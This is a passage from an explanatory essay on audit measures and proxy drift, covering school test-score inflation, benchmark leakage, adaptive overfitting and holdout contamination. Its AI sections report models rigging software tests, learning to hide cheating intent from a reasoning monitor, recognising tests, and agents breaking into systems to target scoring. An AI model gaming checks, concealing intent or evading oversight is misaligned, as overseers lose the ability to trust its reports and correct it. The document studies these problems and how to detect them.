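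*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes the largest comparison, covering 2009 to 2024 except the pandemic years. Across 628 pairs of trends, two-year changes were 0.05 standard deviations more positive on state tests than on NAEP, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. If the gap kept growing at this rate, it would reach 0.25 standard deviations after ten years. But few state tests stay unchanged that long. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states replaced their tests, only 17% of the trends remained comparable.

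An audit measure can also confirm that a reform worked. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, found that the law improved younger pupils' mathematics, particularly among disadvantaged children. By 2007 it had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations. Because scores might have risen anyway, they compared states that already had similar accountability policies before the law with states that had none.

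### Less bias but more noise

NAEP avoids most of the pressure that inflates state scores, but its results are noisy because it tests only a sample. reardon and colleagues estimate that its two-year trends have a reliability of 0.45, so less than half of the variation in measured changes between states is real. In their data for 2015 to 2024, the typical error in one state's measured change is 0.047 standard deviations, about as large as the average gap between the two tests. A single state's disagreement with NAEP over two years is therefore weak evidence of score inflation. In 21 of Ho's cases, the state score rose while the NAEP score fell, but sampling error could have produced many of those falls.

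State tests include nearly every pupil, so they have little sampling error, but they do have linking error. Each year's test reuses only a few questions from earlier years to keep the scale constant, and a different choice of questions would give a slightly different trend. States rarely publish the size of this error. reardon and colleagues estimated it from how much state trends differed between grades, after subtracting the real differences that NAEP suggested. After correction for this error, the reliability of state trends is between 0.49 and 0.61, and the correlation between true state and NAEP trends is between 0.74 and 0.83. Without the correction, the correlation would appear to be only 0.58. The two tests therefore measure much the same progress, though not exactly.

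A more accurate estimate of a state's progress can combine the two. reardon and colleagues first shrink the state test's result towards the average:

predicted NAEP change = average NAEP change + k × (state test's change − average state test change).

In the 2015–24 data, k is about 0.26. If a state's own test shows 0.10 more improvement than the average state test, the best prediction is that its NAEP score will improve by 0.026 more than average. When a NAEP result is also available, the method gives weight to both. The errors below are measured against the change NAEP would show if its results had no error.

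| Estimate of a state's two-year change | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| State test at face value | 0.087 |
| State test minus the average gap | 0.074 |
| NAEP at face value | 0.047 |
| State test after shrinking | 0.033 |
| NAEP and state test combined | 0.027 |

The combined estimate is more accurate than either test alone, but much of the improvement comes from shrinking towards the average. True changes vary so little between states that assuming every state had made average progress would give an error of only about 0.040, less than the error from taking NAEP at face value. The same formulas imply that shrinking the NAEP result towards the average, without using the state test, would reduce the error to about 0.030. Adding the state test reduces it only to 0.027. State tests are more useful in years when NAEP is not given. When reardon and colleagues predicted the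 2022–24 NAEP changes from state tests, using a formula fitted to earlier years, the typical error was about 0.03. For two earlier periods, it was 0.048 and 0.057.

The combined estimate works for measuring progress but not for detecting drift. It assumes the usual relationship between the tests, so if one state starts coaching much more intensively, the formula will count part of the inflated gain as real. A state that wants to detect coaching should report the two trends separately. It should also avoid rewarding schools for the combined figure, because that would give them a reason to inflate the state-test part of it.

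### Other reasons for a gap

reardon and colleagues do not treat the whole gap of 0.05 as inflation, and Ho warns against assuming that only one trend can be "true". A state may teach and test material that NAEP covers lightly, in which case its pupils may have learned exactly what the state wanted. Researchers can check this by sorting both tests' questions by topic and seeing whether the extra gains disappear when they compare like with like. Ho cites two attempts to do so, one of them in California, and neither found that content fully explained the gap. Even a full explanation would not settle the matter. If parents and employers also care about the topics that the state test omits, a difference in content is how reallocation inflates the score.

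Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. In an experiment with 12th-graders, Braun, Kirsch and Yamamoto (2011) found that offering money raised scores on NAEP reading questions, so low effort probably depresses NAEP scores. But Klein and colleagues point out that equally low effort every year does not affect the trend. Effort could explain a growing gap only if pupils tried less hard on each successive NAEP or harder on each successive state test. Researchers can check for this by counting the questions left blank, or by repeating the payment experiment every few years to see whether its effect grows. A change in who takes each test could also create a gap. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities, which may have inflated even its modest NAEP gains.

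Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, argues that lax security is the real cause of inflated scores. His main evidence comes from John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician who found in 1987 that every state was scoring above the national average on commercial elementary tests. Schools often ran these tests themselves, so staff could read the questions in advance, allow extra time and reuse the same version for years. All but one of the tests carried no formal consequences for pupils or teachers, yet their scores were inflated. In *Koretz's Big Con*, Phelps concludes that researchers cannot safely use trends on a test without stakes to check a test with stakes.

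This objection holds for many possible audit tests but is weaker for NAEP. Administrators used the tests Cannell studied for publicity, which is itself a reward. NAEP produces no school results to publicise, and trained staff run it instead of classroom teachers. A useful audit measure therefore has to be independently administered as well as free of formal stakes.

Phelps also proposes ways to test whether high stakes cause score inflation. If they do, inflation should be greater in states with higher stakes and in grades closer to a graduation exam, and coaching alone should raise scores. He finds no such pattern in Cannell's data. However, almost all those scores came from tests without stakes, so the data mainly show whether a state's high-stakes programme inflated scores on its other tests. To settle the question, researchers would have to look for the same patterns in the gap between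 scores on high-stakes tests and NAEP.

Retesting can separate cheating from coaching. If a teacher has corrected pupils' answer sheets, the gain should vanish when outsiders supervise a similar test, but a gain from practising that style of question should remain. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* describes how Chicago used supervised retests in 2002 to check a statistical method for identifying cheating teachers. The results strongly supported the method. But cheating would have to be very common to explain a large gap. If 5% of teachers cheated and each raised their class's scores by half a standard deviation, the citywide average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations. For the gap to keep widening, cheating would also have to become more common or more extreme each year.

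### Audit questions inside the rewarded test

Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit questions into the rewarded test. Some would cover topics the test usually omits, and others would present familiar topics in an unfamiliar style. Pupils would answer the audit and ordinary questions on the same day, under the same security and with much the same motivation, so a growing gap between scores on the two would be hard to attribute to effort or generous timing.

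The audit questions need to be in the test from the start so that analysts know how difficult they are compared with the ordinary questions. Suppose pupils' real ability has not changed, but coaching raises the share who answer the ordinary questions correctly from 60% to 70%, while the share for the audit questions stays at 60%. If the audit questions were there from the start, analysts can see that the gap of 10 percentage points is new and comes from coaching. If officials add them only in the third year, analysts see 70% and 60% and cannot tell whether coaching has worked or the audit questions are simply harder.

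Including audit questions from the start solves this problem, but test designers may not yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers can learn the audit questions too if the same ones return every year. Designers can prepare several sets at the start, establish their difficulty together and use a different set each year. They can also add questions later, once they can see from preparation books what teachers are coaching, and use the original audit questions to put the new ones on the same scale. This works only if teachers have not coached students on the original questions, and it takes up space in the test.

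Where a test has run for years without audit questions, Koretz and Béguin suggest giving ordinary and audit questions to pupils in another state that does not use the test. If 60% of them answer each kind correctly, the two kinds are equally difficult, and the 10-point gap in the original state is probably inflation. But schools in the other state have little reason to take part, and their pupils may follow a different curriculum or skip questions that look hard. Without this comparison, audit questions added late can still show where inflation is worse. If the gap is 15 points in schools with rapidly rising scores and 5 points elsewhere, the fast-rising schools probably have more inflation, although the total amount remains unknown.

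*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials of this method, in mathematics tests for three grades where earlier research had already found score inflation. The audit questions often behaved as expected, even though the trials were severely biased towards finding too little inflation. The results suggest that the method can detect known inflation, but they do not show how precisely it could measure inflation in a new test.

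England instead kept its audit test largely the same from year to year. Its exams regulator, Ofqual, introduced the National Reference Test in 2017 for a sample of pupils about to take GCSEs, the national exams at age 16. The pupils answered questions in English or mathematics. Ofqual kept the questions secret, and neither pupils nor schools received results.

Ofqual needed the test because exam boards had been setting GCSE grades largely by statistics, so that year groups with similar results at age 11 would receive similar grades at 16. This prevented grade inflation, but it could also hide a real improvement in teaching. The reference test could reveal one and give Ofqual grounds to let the share of high grades rise. Keeping the questions constant also avoids most linking error, but a leaked question can distort several years of results, and the content may gradually diverge from what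 schools teach.

### A withheld reward in AI training

Developers of language models can see a proxy diverge from its target within a single experiment. They often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Because these predictions are imperfect, the language model can learn to write answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

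Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured proxy drift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded the gold score without using it in the optimisation.

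They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated training makes highly scored answers more likely. For both methods, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using d, the square root of a standard statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gold score, counted from its starting level, closely followed

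R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that gain. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, picking from about 12 answers gives the highest gold score. Picking from about 1,400 gives answers no better than the original model's, although their proxy scores are much higher. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1).

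Larger proxy models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally allowed the gold score to rise further before it fell. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, and acted much like stopping the training early. Because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, a developer can't use it to decide when to stop, and needs to measure something like the gold score at least occasionally. The gold score was correct by definition in this experiment, but human raters are slower and less consistent, and they have their own biases.

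Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold experiment with several proxies and optimised a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest, which practically eliminated the decline under best-of-n sampling. However, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that groups of reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the models often made the same mistakes. Extra proxies therefore can't fully replace a measure that stays outside the optimisation.

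### Reasoning kept out of the reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can serve as an audit measure. A model rewarded for passing software tests might rig the tests instead of fixing the program. It would earn the same reward either way, but the plan might appear in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a monitor that could read the reasoning caught far more of this cheating than one that saw only the model's actions.

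The developers then turned their audit measure into another proxy by adding the monitor's judgement to the reward, so that the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer mentioned it.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' written reasoning had become less informative, even though the automated graders it uses in training do not see that reasoning. Hiding the text from graders therefore does not guarantee that it will remain a good audit measure. One possible reason is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so habits it learns from rewards for the answer can spread to the reasoning. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed in experiments that this can happen when a grader penalises only the final output. OpenAI's models may have changed for other reasons,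 for instance because they can now do more of a task without writing out the steps.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This weakens the case for treating that model's reasoning as independent of its rewards, though it does not prove that the reasoning became misleading.

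## Keeping test items private and limiting their reuse

NAEP stays useful partly because no school gains anything from a good result. Good results bring AI developers customers and investors, however, so test administrators try to protect their tests by hiding the items. This protection can fail in three ways. Items can leak into a system's training text. Developers can use scores from repeated testing to tune a system without seeing the items. A system may also recognise that it is being tested, or look for the answers or the scoring program, which makes its score a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

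### Leaks into training data

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it copied from the web. A model that has read a test question and its answer may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar one.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, shows how such a leak can be discovered. Each task describes a fault in one of 12 public software projects. A system has to repair the code so that it passes a series of checks the system can't see. But the projects' release notes and the original repairs by human programmers are public too. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on these tasks and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

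Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks required a detail that the description left out, such as a particular name for a new function, so they rejected working repairs. These flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole set, so a system without inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

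Tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible also helped expose the leak. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 of them. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. A system is unlikely to guess an arbitrary name, so passing such a check is evidence that it has been exposed to the original repair or something written about it.

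OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. In one case Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number. This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised any model's score.

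Comparing scores on public and private items can give a rough idea of how much leaks raise scores. Scale AI built a later set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro, partly from public code and partly from start-ups' private code. In 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. Leaks could explain these gaps, but so could harder or more unusual code at the start-ups. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified and recommended Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026.

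ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, also publishes some items and withholds others. In December 2024 it reported that a preview of o3 had solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles and 75.7% of 100 withheld ones. With so few withheld puzzles, the standard error of this 7-point gap is nearly 5 points, so chance could explain it. A difference in difficulty could also explain it, because ARC Prize had not matched the two sets. For the next version, it matched them for difficulty by having people try the puzzles, which makes a gap between the sets easier to interpret.

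Test owners can slow leaks by putting items behind a password or by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the items in their training data and remove them. A canary string works only if developers look for it and nobody has copied the items without it. Test owners can also commission new items from experts instead of using public sources, but these items become less secret once testing begins, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. ARC Prize calls one of its withheld sets "semi-private" for this reason.

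Another approach is to use questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, but all the solutions appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Later models can learn the published solutions, so the supply of usable problems shrinks as more are solved.

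### How repeated scores reveal hidden answers

Developers can also fit a system to a test without any leak, through adaptive reuse. Each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and developers use that information when they change the system in response to the score.

Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 10,000 yes-or-no items. If she answers at random, her expected score is 50%, with a standard error of half a point. If she submits 1,000 sets of random answers, all prepared in advance, the best will probably score about 51.6%. The same luck inflates the recorded gains of winning product tests.

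When somebody fixes k systems in advance and tests them on n items, the probability that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)), which is 2.3 percentage points for k = 1,000 systems and n = 10,000 items. The error scales roughly as √(log(k)/n), so even a large increase in k raises it only slightly.

The contestant can do much better by using the scores. She keeps the 500 or so sets of answers that scored above 50%, and for each item she takes the answer that most of them gave. On average, a kept set matches the hidden answers on about 50.4% of the items. When she combines 500 sets, their random errors largely cancel and these tiny advantages add up, so her combined answers will score about 57%. She would still score 50% on new items from the same source, since she has learnt nothing about the subject.

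*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack and proves that its gain can grow as √(k/n). With k = 1,000 submissions and n = 10,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.32, or about 30 points. The proof leaves out a constant, so the formula shows how the gain can grow but does not predict its size. The following table compares √(k/n) with the error for systems fixed in advance and the approximate gain from the majority vote, in percentage points, for a test of 10,000 items.

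| Submissions | Error if fixed in advance (95% limit) | √(k/n) | Gain from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 32 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 100 | 21 |

A better attack is possible if the owner reports exact scores. The contestant can change one answer at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and learn all 10,000 answers from about 10,000 submissions.

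An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a label of +1 or −1, all random, so no method could predict the label more than 50% of the time. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training records, then kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout. About 500 useless attributes will pass this seemingly sensible check by luck. A predictor built from 500 such attributes scored over 63% on the holdout, because the analyst had used the same records to choose the attributes and to test the predictor.

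Adaptive reuse shows up as a gap between scores on the reused items and scores on fresh ones, so an owner without fresh items cannot detect it from the test scores. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, therefore divides the hidden answers into two parts. Contestants can see their scores on one part on the public leaderboard throughout the competition. Kaggle uses the other part to decide the winner and reveals those scores only at the end.

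### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Limiting the number of submissions reduces the danger but also slows honest work. Dwork and colleagues, like Blum and Hardt, instead limit how much each answer reveals.

With the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, the analyst never sees the held-out records. She submits each idea to a program that scores it on both the training records and the holdout. If the two scores are within a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training score. She could have calculated that herself, so she learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The program also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to work out a holdout score by submitting many slightly different ideas.

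This works because checking an idea that does equally well on both sets reveals almost nothing about the holdout. In theory, the number of ideas an analyst can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out records, provided that few enough of those ideas fit the training records much better than new ones. In the simulation with random labels, the program prevented the false 63% result. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did help predict the label, the analyst could still find a good predictor.

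The formal guarantee requires far too much data for ordinary use. By the formula in the proof, checking 1,000 ideas to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 7 million held-out records, even with a budget of one unit. The simulations used looser settings than the proof requires and worked with 10,000 records. The program also needs a meaningful training score, which someone testing a language model from outside rarely has. Public items of the same kind and difficulty as the private ones might serve instead.

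Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where contestants mainly need to know their best score so far. The owner chooses a step, such as one percentage point. If a contestant's best score is 70% and a new submission gets 70.6%, the leaderboard still shows 70%. If the next submission gets 71.4%, the leaderboard shows 71%. A worse submission also leaves the displayed score at 70%, so the contestant can't tell a slightly better attempt from a much worse one. This withholds most of the information that the majority-vote attack relies on.

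With a step of one point, the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are, which limits how much a contestant can learn. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score grows at most as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions on n items. Leaving out the constant again, this is about 12 points for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 items, and only about 13 points for a million submissions. The guarantee is still poor for a contest decided by fractions of a point. They also show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n), the rate for systems fixed in advance.

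A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically from how much two submissions differ item by item. If they disagree on only 4% of 10,000 items, the step is about 0.2 points, so a small difference in score is enough for two similar systems to count as distinct. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on this version with 4,000 hidden labels. Scores on Kaggle's usual leaderboard soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among the same number of random submissions.

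They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs, and the ranking hardly changed. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an accurate ranking, but it doesn't show that the contest needed the Ladder. Other researchers have found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

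### What happened to heavily reused tests

The theory describes what a determined opponent could do. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined what ordinary researchers had done by comparing public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. It found little overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than one point of accuracy.

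One competition on predicting how people vote received 35,247 submissions for a public test set of 249,344 items. The worst-case formula gives an error of about 38 points, but the public and final scores were almost identical. The competitions where these scores diverged mostly had very small or badly divided test sets. One had a public test set of 90 items. Another had about 4,000, but they came from only seven people, so they contained much less information than 4,000 independent items would. A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and final scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

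Kaggle contestants have a good reason not to overfit, because prizes depend on the final scores, but a company that advertises its score on a public test does not. In this respect, the company is more like the researchers who competed on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For almost a decade, they repeatedly tested image-recognition systems on the same pictures and published the best results, with no second set of hidden pictures to check those results.

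Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, then hired online workers to identify which ones showed the right object. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet ones. The best ImageNet system fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early system, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

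These falls look like the result of years of tuning to the old pictures. But the order of the systems hardly changed, and the newer ones had not lost their advantage. On ImageNet, the two scores roughly followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A system that scored 70% on the old pictures would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, so a 10-point advantage grows to about 11 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so the advantage grew even more. If later systems had improved because they were tuned to the old pictures, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

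Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. They made three new ImageNet sets, which differed in how often workers had to agree that a picture showed the named object. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the pictures workers chose most often and 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched the original in how often workers chose its pictures. All the pictures had correct labels and came from the same source, so seemingly minor choices about which to include changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

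Even the closest match was imperfect, because only about ten workers had judged each picture. Some pictures seemed, by chance, clearer than they were, so matching on these judgements let harder pictures into the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) collected the judgements again, corrected for this bias, and estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

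The lack of damage from reuse might have several explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers unknowingly follow something like the Ladder, because they pay attention to a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. Another possible explanation is that researchers try systems that already do well on the training pictures, rather than every possible set of answers, and these systems tend to resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that a test can be reused more times before its scores become unreliable when the systems make similar mistakes. Two systems can agree on 85% of the pictures and still differ in accuracy by up to 15 points, so researchers can still make real progress with similar systems.

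The retest does not rule out all harm, because tuning might have raised every system's old score by about the same amount, leaving the order unchanged. To check this, researchers would need new pictures chosen in exactly the same way as the old ones. Recht and colleagues point out that such pictures would have been available if the original creators had randomly split a larger collection and kept half of it hidden for several years. Without that holdout, researchers had to rebuild the test and then try to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of harder pictures.

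### Systems that recognise or seek out a test

Keeping items secret doesn't help when a system can recognise a test from its form. Suppose a company tests whether a programming assistant will delete files without permission. If the assistant asks permission whenever a task looks like a test, but not in ordinary work, it can pass 10,000 items that nobody has leaked or reused and still delete a customer's files without asking.

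A model's written reasoning can show signs of this. In the task that required "edit_only", GPT-5.2 noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. That was harmless in itself, but it shows that a model can take account of how it will be graded. As an audit measure, written reasoning has the weaknesses already described, and a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to give a model the same task in an obviously artificial setting and in one that resembles ordinary work, and compare its behaviour.

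A system that can run programs or use the internet can also look for the answers. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the scoring worked. Testers can make such searches harder by cutting off internet access and keeping the scoring program on a separate machine. They can also read records of what the system did, since the score alone may not show whether the system stole an answer or worked it out. But strict isolation can make a test look less like ordinary work, which makes it easier for the system to recognise as a test. Testers may therefore need a secure test for measuring ability and a more realistic one for observing behaviour.

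### The price of secrecy

Keeping test items private prevents outsiders from correcting them. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported a revision on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 12 are public.

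A system that solved a faulty problem correctly might receive no credit, so the old scores were probably too low. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a technology company's blog post, says that scores rose across the board after the revision while the rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, the errors misled people about how much mathematics the systems could do, but did little to mislead them about which system was better.

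Publishing everything would not have guaranteed accuracy, because hard items take time and skill to check even when anyone can see them. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, and three experts had reviewed each one before release. OpenAI still found serious flaws in an audit about 18 months later, in which at least six engineers examined each task.

A small public sample can reveal widespread faults if the owner chooses it at random. If 42% of the problems in a collection are faulty, a random sample of 12 would contain about five faulty ones on average, and the chance of it containing none is roughly one in 700. A hand-picked sample of the clearest problems would be much weaker evidence about the rest. Owners can also let independent experts inspect the private items under a confidentiality agreement, or publish old items when they replace them. Epoch AI's test on open Erdős problems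 depends less on trust, because the problems are public and Epoch has published some of the solutions as proofs that a computer can check.

Test items can also be hidden from some developers but not others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to a subset of it. This does not show that OpenAI trained its models on those problems, but rival developers could not have done so. Problems withheld from OpenAI can help check whether access raised its models' scores. Suppose an OpenAI model scores 80% on the problems OpenAI can see and 65% on the withheld ones, while other companies' models score about the same on both. Greater difficulty would not explain the gap, because it would affect the other models too.

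The check needs many reserved problems, and Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has only 43 problems in total. If about half of these were reserved and a model solved half the problems in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 points, at least as large as the gap in the example. An owner who wants to reassure outsiders therefore has to reserve enough items for a useful comparison, as well as state that some are out of reach.

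### When a holdout becomes a target

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) connects benchmarks with Goodhart's law in its abstract, noting the criticism that competition leads researchers to exploit peculiarities in the data. Better secrecy can't fully solve this, because if customers choose a model by its score on a private test, developers still have a reason to raise that score by any means available, including legitimate ones.

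Suppose a private test contains 10,000 new faults in Python programs, and the owner replaces them every month. No item leaks, and no developer can tune a system to a particular set. A developer can still buy 100,000 similar faults and train a model on them. The model will get better at repairing Python programs and will do well on each month's new items. But people may have been using the score to judge general programming ability, and the model may be no better at designing a program or working in another language. Texas teachers who concentrated on the topics in the state test produced the same kind of gap between scores and broader ability. Adding more items of the same kind would reduce the error from adaptive reuse, but it would not close this gap.

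Holdout groups of people face the same pressure when a company bases a team's goal on their results. Adaptive reuse is less of a worry, because a company that checks its holdout group four times a year takes few measurements, each over many users.

The test that guides development should be separate from the one that checks it. Developers can use the first as often as they like. Someone outside the development team should keep the second, use it rarely and include items of a different kind from those in the first. Developers should act on a bad result from the second test, but once they have revised the system in response, the same items are no longer an independent check. Kaggle avoids this problem by ending a competition when it reveals the final scores. If it ran another round with the same hidden answers, contestants would already know something about them from those scores, and Kaggle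 would need new items to choose a winner fairly.

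## How people in a holdout are exposed anyway, and how to correct for it

People in a holdout talk to their friends, change doctors and borrow other people's phones, so some of them usually receive the change they were supposed to go without. Replacing the holdout is harder than writing new items for a leaked test, because the hospital or company would lose months or years of records, so it needs to know how many people were exposed.

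### How exposure shrinks the difference

Suppose a change reaches a share t of the main group and a share c of the holdout, and has the same effect on everyone it reaches. Then

observed difference = true effect × (t − c).

If the change reaches the whole main group and 30% of the holdout, t is 1 and c is 0.3, so the comparison shows 70% of the true effect. A feature that raises use by 2% would appear to raise it by 1.4%.

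A smaller difference also takes more people to detect. The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/(t − c)², which in this example is 1/0.49, or about two. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* calls this the inverse-square rule. Only the gap between t and c matters, so if some of the main group never receive the change, the required sample grows as much as it would if the same percentage of the holdout did receive it.

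| Exposed in main group | Exposed in holdout | Share of the effect that shows | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 100% | 30% | 70% | 2 times |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 4 times |
| 85% | 40% | 45% | 4.9 times |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 11 times |

The last row resembles CAP, a British trial of screening for prostate cancer. According to *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer*, 60% of the men assigned to screening did not receive it, while 10 to 15% of the others did. The share of unassigned men who are screened can also grow during a long comparison. *Prostate-specific antigen testing and opportunistic prostate cancer screening* used English medical records from the years of the CAP trial to estimate how many men of similar age had a screening test anyway. The estimate was 10% after five years, 23% after ten and 36% after fifteen.

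Someone looking for proxy drift is more likely to miss the loss in the target than the gain in the proxy. Suppose a company's changes raise time spent by 5% and cancellations by 3%, and its holdout can detect differences as small as 1.2% in time spent and 2.8% in cancellations. If 30% of the holdout is exposed, the measured differences shrink to 3.5% and 2.1%. The company will probably still see the gain in time spent, its proxy, but may well miss the rise in cancellations, which is the harm to its target.

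### Correcting with records of who was exposed

If the company recorded who received the change, analysts can estimate t and c and divide the observed difference by t − c. In the first example, dividing 1.4% by 0.7 gives the true 2%. This is a simple case of the instrumental-variables method, which *An IV for the RCT* (Sussman and Hayward, 2010) describes for medical trials. The division enlarges the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so it does not make a non-significant result significant.

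Dropping the exposed members of the holdout, or counting them with the main group, can bias the comparison, because people who obtain a treatment against their assignment tend to differ from the rest. Sussman and Hayward call traditional methods of this kind flawed for this reason. *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* gives an example from TARGET, a trial of surgery for children with hearing loss. Children with worse hearing were more likely to have surgery outside the trial's plan, and there was evidence that they also benefited more from it. Dropping these children from the control group would have left the milder cases and made surgery look less useful than it was.

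Dividing by t − c keeps everyone in the group to which chance assigned them. *What are the statistical implications of treatment non‐compliance in cluster randomized trials* sets out what the method assumes, besides random assignment and a real gap between t and c:

- Assignment affects the outcome only by changing who is exposed. This fails if people in the main group also change their diet because they know doctors are watching them.
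- Nobody does the opposite of their assignment, obtaining the change only if they are in the holdout.
- One group's exposure does not affect another group's outcomes. With individual assignment, the same has to hold between people.

Even if all this holds, the estimate applies only to people whose exposure follows their assignment. It does not apply to people who would have got the change in either group, and they may be the most eager or the sickest.

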